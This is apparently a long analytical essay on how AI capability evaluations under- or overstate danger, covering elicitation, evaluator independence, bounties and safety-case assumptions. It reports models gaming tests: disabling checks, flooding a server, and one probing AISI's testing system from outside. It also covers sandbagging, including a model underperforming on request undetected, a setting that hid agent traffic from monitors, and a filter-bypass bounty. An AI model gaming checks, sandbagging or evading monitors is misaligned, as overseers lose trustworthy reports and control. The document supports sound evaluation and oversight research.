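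The results of black-box testing depend heavily on which prompts and techniques the tester tries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research finding that such testing detects too few risks. In the password experiments, fine-tuning recovered abilities that prompting missed, but fine-tuning a closed model normally requires at least grey-box access.

Some companies have given outside testers more access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the release candidates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. Seeing the reasoning helps a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or has misread the instructions.

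Knowledge of the developer's systems can matter as much as access to the model. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the company's monitors ignored it. METR said some of the weaknesses it found were "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An attacker without inside help would probably have had to look for much longer.

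AI companies pay some evaluators but not others. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free tokens. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI arm became its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

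Even unpaid evaluators can have reasons to avoid antagonizing the companies they evaluate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so an evaluator that annoys a company may not be invited back. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of independence, but the prospect of such an offer could influence other evaluators.

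The pool of qualified evaluators is also small, and they often share professional networks and ideas about risk with the staff they assess, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators and staff may therefore overlook the same attack, even if no one has paid the evaluators to ignore it.

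A company can also influence when outside reviews happen. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers may be more willing to invite one-off reviews when they expect good news. In one safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the developer promises outside tests of safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them.

Companies and evaluators spent much of autumn 2026 arguing about what evaluators could publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. Reuters then learned from two people familiar with the negotiations that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies were considering having employees watch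 the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. Anthropic said it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking sign-off on reports as a whole. By its account, its edits mostly take out confidential details, and evaluators are free to disclose any major redactions.

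The contracts that followed give evaluators more freedom to publish than that dispute suggested. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic, and Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

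Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. That seems right, although the terms still give Apollo far more than a week of questions and answers. The harder problem is that trade secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information. A good scaffold or a description of how a model was trained might show exactly why the model is dangerous, but competitors would want that information too.

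### Stein-Perlman's critique of the companies' reports

Companies do most of the testing themselves, and readers have to judge it from the companies' published reports. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies rarely explained why their results showed that a model was safe.

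OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI described its models as being on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't say what test result would show they had reached that point. DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI still concluded that its models didn't succeed often enough to be dangerous, without saying what success rate would be high enough.

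A company that hasn't said which evaluation score would change its mind has less reason to try to elicit a higher score. If it finds 70% reassuring, it may also be reassured by 80%.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies elicited their models poorly. He gave several examples besides Meta's buffer-overflow tests:

- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model.
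- DeepMind originally reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later gave the model several attempts, the figure became about 0.72.
- OpenAI and Anthropic allowed one attempt at such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that somebody could probably improve a 10% success rate a great deal.

DeepMind's correction is the best of these examples because the company changed its own figure and the reason is clear. The RE-Bench comparison is weaker because Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman only assumes that poorer elicitation explains the gap. If he is right, METR's extra effort made about ten times as much difference as moving from one model to the next.

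Stein-Perlman calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. His conclusion that reported capabilities are substantially below the true ones is plausible for 2025, but a handful of chosen cases can't show how large the typical gap was. A reader of the article made the reasonable objection that the tests of the time didn't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model could score very well and still be of little use to a real attacker. That would justify high thresholds, but the companies would still need to explain them.

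The companies' practice changed after the article, though the article may not have been the cause. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that they had started to rely on safeguards in their safety arguments, and less on the claim that their models lacked dangerous abilities. That month OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to see what an attacker could make it do. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests that included laboratory planning and hacking, and let the testers use their own methods. The Astra system card gives a numerical threshold for its virology test and explains where the number comes from, which is much closer to what Stein-Perlman had asked for.

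Weak elicitation does less harm when a company relies on safeguards for a closed model, because the company already assumes the model has the dangerous ability. Relying on safeguards doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can remove them. It also doesn't help a company decide whether a model has reached the next capability threshold.

### Reasons to report too much

Testers often have better access to closed models than attackers do, and they can start work before any outsider has the model. But this head start is short, perhaps a month, and after release attackers can work on the model for as long as it remains available, which for an open-weight model means indefinitely.

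Evaluators also have reasons other than money to try hard. Researchers at AISI or METR build reputations by finding what others missed, and many took the job because they worry about the risks. For these people, V may be much higher than an estimate based on their employer's finances, but deadlines still limit how long they can spend on an evaluation.

Companies may even gain from alarming results. A model that can break into a browser is clearly good at programming, and a warning about it attracts customers, journalists and investors. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview for this reason. The suspicion is understandable, since both Anthropic and OpenAI are considering stock market listings, but independent tests settle it better than guesses about motives. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's own ranges support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually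 capable.

Microsoft is a useful comparison because it defended its overestimates as caution, and caution was also in its interest. Rating a flaw too high did Microsoft little harm, since it had already written the patch and its customers were the ones who had to install it sooner than necessary. Rating a flaw too low could have left those customers open to attack and damaged Microsoft's reputation.

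An AI company is in the same position only if a high score does it little harm. The launch of GPT-6 Astra suggests this is sometimes true. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the model its highest rating for cybersecurity risk and began rolling it out anyway. Such a rating may require expensive safeguards, but it doesn't stop the company from selling the model, and it also serves as advertising.

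The motive changes if a high score would stop the release. If the finding that was worth $150,000 to the tester's employer also delayed a product by a month and lost $5 million in sales, V would be about minus $4.85 million. A company that cared only about money wouldn't pay for the first week of testing, let alone the third. Real companies test anyway because of the law, their published commitments, their staff and their reputations. But those pressures mostly require a company to run an evaluation, not to make the extra effort needed for it to be likely to succeed.

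A rule meant to keep dangerous models off the market by penalizing high scores needs someone other than the company to do the testing. Otherwise, it also rewards the company for not finding out which of its models are dangerous.

### Bounties and public challenges

A bounty raises the tester's V directly. If somebody offered $500,000 for demonstrating the ability in the hypothetical example, an outside team with the same weekly costs would work for eight weeks and have a 59% chance of success, close to the attacker's 64%. A bounty of $25,000 wouldn't cover even the first week. Small prizes can still attract people who enjoy the problem, want the credit or whose time is cheaper, but they won't buy months of work from a professional team.

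In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic offered modest prizes for getting past new filters on Claude. It first offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total. The revised filters refused fewer harmless questions and may have been easier to beat, so the comparison doesn't prove that having more participants made the difference. Still, two months of failure by motivated people was a poor guide to what others would manage against a slightly different system.

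Both rounds tested safeguards. The participants tried to get answers that the model could already give, so the results provide little evidence about whether it had abilities that nobody had yet elicited. A bounty for capability would look more like Cloudflare's Heartbleed challenge. The AI developer would publish a specific negative claim, such as that its model can't finish a certain cyber range for less than $10,000, and pay the first person to disprove it.

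A public competition would work well in hacking, where a computer can check the results and contestants can attack a harmless copy of a real system. It would work badly in biology, where results are slow to check and asking the public to design the best route to a dangerous virus could cause the harm the competition was meant to prevent. A company could run a private contest among vetted experts instead, but that would exclude most of the people who could enter a public one.

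### Independent testers and legal protection

Governments have begun to require outside reviews, but few of the new rules address elicitation. Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and bills as of October 2026. Illinois will require large developers to hire a financially independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the text that Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote, the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements. A company could pass by showing that it followed its published framework, even if the framework called for weak tests.

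California will let evaluators earn an official designation but won't require developers to use them. Connecticut is trying out a voluntary scheme in which companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also to prefer a lenient evaluator. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

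Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the payer from the evaluator by routing industry money through an intermediary. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result. At present, a company that limits access may get a report that the evaluator found nothing dangerous. Under their proposal, it would get a report that the evaluator couldn't tell, which is less useful for publicity and gives the company a reason to be more open.

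A competitor might be the most motivated tester. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to agreeing to test each other's models. Each has the skills and computing power to do this thoroughly and would benefit commercially from finding a problem. But each would also know that its own model would be tested too, so the two might find it convenient to go easy on each other.

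Legal protection makes it less risky for evaluators to try as hard as attackers. An evaluator who spends weeks trying to get a closed model to help with an attack looks much like an attacker, and risks losing their account or being sued. A draft federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators get legal protection in their contracts.

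Both measures cover only people whom a government or a company has already approved. Project Zero and Palisade retested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o without such approval. They didn't need it because anyone could buy access to the models and the tasks were public. Protecting anyone who does good-faith research would make more retests like theirs possible. The protection would have to exclude people who merely claim to be researchers, perhaps by requiring researchers to register their plans in advance and report their findings to the developer first.

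## Where does the comparison with software security fail?

The case for applying the lessons of software security to AI evaluations has three premises and a conclusion:

- Capable experts judged some software flaws unexploitable, and other people later exploited them.
- The experts were wrong because they had tried fewer methods, for less time and with less to gain.
- People who evaluate AI models work under similar limits.
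- Evaluations therefore probably report some dangerous capabilities as absent when a determined actor could elicit them.

The conclusion is almost certainly true, but partly because it is a weak claim. It leaves open which evaluations missed something and by how much, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know both. It also barely depends on the comparison with software, since Project Zero and Palisade each raised an unchanged model's score from low to high. Software security is useful mainly because it has decades of cases in which someone eventually learned the right answer, so anyone can study how careful people got it wrong.

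Microsoft's published errors were all overestimates, but that doesn't show that AI evaluators usually rate models too high. A top rating from Microsoft counted as wrong whenever no public exploit appeared in time, which can happen simply because attackers weren't interested in the flaw. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not anybody wants to use it. If evaluators overstate danger, the reasons are different, and the evidence has to come from AI testing.

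Effort also explains less than the second premise suggests. Cloudflare's engineers tried for days to steal the company's key and failed. Outsiders then did it within hours, largely because they had a busier server to attack and searched for the right thing. Similarly, once a company releases a model, thousands of people with different ideas can work on it, and one may try something the testers never considered, even if the testers worked just as hard.

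The third premise is true of many testers, but those who work on closed models have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle settle whether people can misuse an existing model, provided that testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think current evaluations fall well short of that standard. Testers have little advantage once the weights are public, so the comparison with software is strongest for open-weight models.

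### How capabilities differ from flaws

People who rate software security usually have a natural dividing line, because an attacker either can or can't run code on the target. A model's capability comes in degrees. On Irregular's challenges in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% at the Easy level, 30% at Medium, 39% at Hard and zero at Elite. Turning those figures into a yes or no requires choosing a threshold. A rater who overlooks a way to run code has always missed something important, but if an evaluator measures 30% when the true figure is 40%, the error may not change any decision.

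A model that scores just below a threshold can still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might narrowly fail at every part of a task, look safe, and then pick up the missing skill from information it sees while working.

Danger also depends on who is using the model. An expert hacker with a weak model can still do anything the expert could do alone, so the model's contribution, which researchers call uplift, is the difference between what the person achieves with it and without it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that AISI's tests on its Zero Energy range didn't measure uplift. The models worked alone in those tests, which shows what somebody with no hacking skill might delegate to them but not how much they would add to a skilled team.

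A missed flaw in software is usually easier to correct than a missed capability in a model with published weights. A patch removes the flaw from every machine whose owner installs it. The developer of a closed model can act even faster, because a new safeguard on its own servers reaches all users at once. But nobody can recall published weights. Every copy keeps whatever ability the testers missed, and later scaffolds and tools may bring out more. The remaining defence is to protect the targets, which works reasonably well for software, but there is no equivalent of a quick patch against biological threats.

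Exploits also take far less time to test than laboratory work. Even within cryptography, the time needed to check a result can vary a lot. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found on encryption methods. One, on the HAWK digital signature scheme, runs from start to finish, so the researchers could simply test it. The other, on a simplified version of the AES cipher, exists only on paper. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

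Slow checking limits how many attempts an attacker can make, but it also makes the testers' results less reliable. Testers can't check most biological answers in a laboratory, so they rely on written questions, and scores on those can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

### Real ceilings and apparent ones

Some models can't do certain tasks, just as some software flaws can't be exploited. On several benchmarks, scores stopped rising long before the token budget ran out. Neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges, and Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. These may be real limits, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

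The attack on AES shows how convincing an apparent limit on a model's ability can be, even when it's false. AES encrypts data by repeating the same scrambling step, called a round. The version Anthropic studied has ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer. At first, Claude wouldn't engage with the problem. It reported finding nothing because there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so don't try.

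After that one message, Claude rewrote the software directing its work so that it would look for new ideas, and it made some progress on six rounds. The researcher then asked for an attack on seven rounds and sent three more substantive prompts, which mostly told Claude to keep going and not to switch to an easier cipher. The resulting attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack of its type. It poses no threat because it leaves three rounds unbroken and needs an impossible amount of data. But an evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have reported a failure and could have cited Claude's explanation of why the task was too hard.

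A ceiling is more believable when very different methods all stop at about the same point, and when the model's transcripts show serious attempts that failed for lack of a particular skill. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes close to this for hacking, since the model still failed after extra training, and its transcripts showed that it managed time poorly and misused tools. But a ceiling measured on one model is weak evidence about the next, whereas a software flaw that is truly unexploitable stays that way until somebody changes the software or the system around it.

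### Evidence that evaluations overstate danger

A simulated network can be easier to attack than a real one. Zero Energy had three separate groups of Windows machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual computers. But according to Zorz, nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. AISI had also switched off Windows defences that protect stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

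A misconfigured router also let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the models as having started with a foothold, although they had no login credentials. The result is therefore much better evidence that Astra can take over a network from the inside than that it can break in. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

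The lack of defenders probably matters more than the router. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs all took hours, which might have given an alert security team time to notice and respond. Other differences would help a real attacker. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, all of which can offer ways in, and the models had no internet access or human help. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for the models' technical skill but not for their chance of success against a company whose staff are paying attention.

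Scores can also be too high because answers have leaked. In 2025, CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, searched its old test records for solutions that models had reached improperly. On 40 Cybench challenges, GPT-5 had found answers or walkthroughs online three times and o3 once. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left one answer in a configuration file the models could read.

Other models passed automatic grading without doing the task. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific software flaw to make a server stop responding. It sent the server an endless stream of random data instead, and the grader counted that as a success. o4-mini passed five of 498 programming tasks by disabling checks in the code or adding special handling for the tests.

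To see how much this can inflate a score, let s be the share of runs that count as successes, and let u be the share of all runs that count as successes only because reviewers missed the cheating. The model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated, so its honest success rate lies between

s − u and s

For o4-mini, the five cases were 1% of the tasks, so they raised its score by at most one percentage point. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Attempts were much more common, however, and its search may have missed some.

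Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The estimates for individual models are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

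These figures aren't estimates of u. Gray Swan tested agents on ordinary work, and some of what it counts as cheating would not raise a score on a hacking test. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was using. A rate of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores on dangerous capability tests are false. But if a model scored 70% on such a test, and reviewers had overlooked cheating that produced successes in 30% of all runs, its success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

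So the reliability of the scores depends a lot on whether anybody reads the transcripts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, and that more capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to do so. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected its published scores. Asking the models wouldn't be enough, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system.

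Evaluators also have to decide which shortcuts a real attacker could use. Looking up a published walkthrough inflates a score, because no walkthrough exists for a real company's network. Attacking a machine outside the permitted area breaks the rules of the test, but those rules wouldn't bind a real attacker. Discarding every run in which a model cheated would therefore make some models look less dangerous than they are.

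### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence that written tests overstate danger comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everybody worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

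The participants had five tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

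| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who kept up attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, but it did seem to help people get started and make progress. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

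Because almost nobody finished, the null result is decent evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a rough calculation using the formula from the Heartbleed case, someone who thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or do nothing should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40% after a null result. If the alternative were a tripling, the chance would fall from 50% to just over 20%.

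The result still contrasts sharply with the written tests, on which leading models were already outperforming experts. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Poor elicitation may explain some of the difficulty, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

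Supporters of stricter precautions have good replies. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and a trained biologist might ask better questions and catch the mistakes. They couldn't study outside the sessions, and some of those who got further might have finished with more time. The models date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

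The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker. It supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and split the process into separate tasks, so participants never had to carry a single project from beginning to end.

There is little other evidence from real laboratories. Hong and colleagues found only short or very small studies, with at most ten participants, and most research on human performance has tested written planning. The large benefit in the written study that CSIS described is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a novice can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out. An evaluation that tests only the plan will overstate what a novice can do, but it may be quite accurate for someone who already has the practical skills.

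### HAWK and the ageing of old ratings

Software security and AI evaluation now overlap, because AI models find and exploit software flaws themselves. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browser and operating system targets. Most existing exploitability ratings predate models like this, so they are forecasts about attackers with weaker tools.

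HAWK shows how quickly an expert assessment can become outdated. It is a method for creating digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) attributes it to an international team that included researchers from Leiden and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

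HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice could use it in an attack. They hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Claude found it. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction of

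2^64 / 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million times

The Anthropic researcher who worked with Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but restoring the intended security would mean doubling the key size, which would remove much of its appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026).

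Nobody was using HAWK yet, and the review was meant to find such weaknesses before anyone relied on it. People have also found serious flaws late in these competitions without AI. For example, another candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The two years of review weren't necessarily full-time work, so the 60 hours can't be compared directly with the experts' effort. Still, the $100,000 is well within a criminal group's budget, and it bought a result that the reviewers had missed.

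Ratings of ordinary flaws can become outdated in the same way. Suppose that exploiting a flaw would earn an attacker $50,000 but take $200,000 of specialist work. An analyst would be right to call exploitation unlikely. If a model can later do the same work for $10,000, the rating becomes wrong even though the flaw hasn't changed. Low ratings that depend on the cost of the work are the most likely to become outdated this way. A rating based on a technical barrier, such as a memory layout that makes an overflow harmless, should last longer.

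If an evaluation understates what models can do, people who rely on it will rate software flaws as less serious than they are. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Organisations can use the same models to check old ratings, and Anthropic expects designers of encryption methods to do this routinely. But models, like people, can dismiss a promising attack too early. One copy of Claude rejected the key idea behind the HAWK attack as infeasible before a second copy found a way to make it work.

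## How can an evaluation allow for what it failed to elicit?

A measured score shows the least a model can do, but a company deciding whether to release the model needs a level of capability that it probably won't exceed in an attacker's hands. Redwood Research argues that testers can sometimes find such a level by replacing whatever worries them with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, then measuring what the stand-in achieves.

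### What Redwood Research's bounds assume

Human-bounding elicitation uses a red team as a proxy for the people who might misuse the model. Because the model could behave more dangerously after release than it did during the test, generalization-bounding elicitation tests a specially prompted or trained version in its place.

Human-bounding elicitation works if the red team has more labour and skill than the attackers. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try. When researchers publish a new technique, the red team can read about it and test again. But a red team can't match everyone who will ever work on a published model, and Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team equivalent to the whole machine learning research community.

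Generalization-bounding elicitation is harder to justify. The easier method is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing. Testers first list the reasons the model might underperform. Some of these, such as reluctance to do harm, would show up across many tasks, so the helpful-only training has probably removed them. But a model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on only the few tasks that matter most, and the training might miss this. Testers therefore have to argue separately that such sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood thought that models at the time weren't capable of it. That is harder to assume now that GPT-6 Astra has shown it can underperform on request and usually avoid detection.

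The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works if the model would also sandbag on the training examples, and if training then removes the habit. Redwood describes several ways it can fail:

- A developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that sandbags on only one of the test tasks never does so in training, so the training can't correct it.
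- The people who write the examples or grade the answers may be worse at the task than the model is.
- The best strategy for a model may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to imitate people could make them worse.
- In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid ever trying the strategies that would earn a reward.

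People can often fix the last problem by naming a strategy and telling the model to try it. Something similar happened when a researcher told Claude not to give up on AES. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and accepts that companies will simplify, as long as outsiders can see their assumptions.

### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose making that disclosure compulsory. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind any evaluation they rely on and defend them to outside experts. The paper lists three assumptions for existing models: that the testers have considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and that the elicitation was adequate. Another seven concern forecasts about future models, including the assumption that warning signs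 will appear long enough before the danger for somebody to catch them.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, testers only have to elicit more than attackers could, which is easier if the testers have better access to the model. To rule out harm by a model acting on its own, testers have to come close to eliciting everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart know of no current way to justify assuming that testers have done this.

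Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, regulators could stop development if an evaluation found unacceptable danger or if the developer's justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". The two think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so a regulator who applied this rule literally would probably have to halt work on the most advanced models now. Barnett and Thiergart would accept that result, but many governments wouldn't.

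Disclosing an evaluation's assumptions would be useful even without the power to stop development. If Meta had listed its assumptions in 2024, readers would have seen that its low hacking scores applied to an attacker with no debugger and no chance to correct a mistake.

Companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those for nuclear plants, as an "aspirational north star".

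### Curves and plateaus

The simplest improvement to an evaluation is to report a capability curve, which plots the score against the compute budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, more compute would probably have raised it further. AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports both how reliably they succeed and how hard a task they can complete. This helps distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. But a curve covers only the scaffold, tools and model version that the testers used, so it doesn't show how much a better scaffold would add.

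Testers can also keep raising the budget until performance levels off. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped getting further as the budget grows. A plateau is good evidence that a larger budget for the same method won't help, but weaker evidence about other methods. On HealthBench, for example, scores levelled off in long attempts but rose with repeated attempts.

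Some plateaus are also misleading. On The Last Ones, a tester who recorded only whether the model finished would have seen scores of zero up to 30 million tokens, and could have mistaken that for the limit of the model's ability. Counting completed steps makes this mistake less likely.

### What another 20-fold increase might do

AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token limit rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. Suppose a tester wants to know what an attacker could do with 20 times more again, or 1 billion tokens. If the horizon grows by the same factor as before, it will reach

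14 × (14 / 2) = 98 hours

or about two and a half working weeks. For a budget of B tokens, the same trend gives a horizon in hours of

h(B) = 14 × (B / 50 million)^0.65

where the exponent is ln 7 / ln 20. But two measurements fit many other curves equally well. The table compares four of them. The 11 million column is a budget halfway between the two measured ones on a logarithmic scale.

| How the horizon grows | 2.5 million tokens | 11 million | 50 million | 1 billion |
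|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the same factor for every 20-fold increase | 2 hours | 5.3 | 14 | 98 |
| More slowly, with the logarithm of the factor halving each time | 2 hours | 6.3 | 14 | 37 |
| By the same number of hours each time | 2 hours | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| By the same factor up to 50 million tokens, then not at all | 2 hours | 5.3 | 14 | 14 |

A test at 11 million tokens would help separate the first three curves, although real estimates may be too imprecise to tell 5.3 hours from 6.3. No test at or below 50 million tokens could separate the first curve from the last, because the two are identical up to that point.

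AISI's other results don't settle whether the curve will flatten. It found that the fewest tokens any model needs for a task grow roughly as the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens were the only limit, a 20-fold larger budget would therefore lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold. The actual increase was sevenfold, so something else, perhaps unreliability on long tasks, was probably already limiting the models. That is a reason to expect the curve to flatten. But the billion-token run on MirrorCode suggests that gains can continue well past 50 million tokens on some kinds of work.

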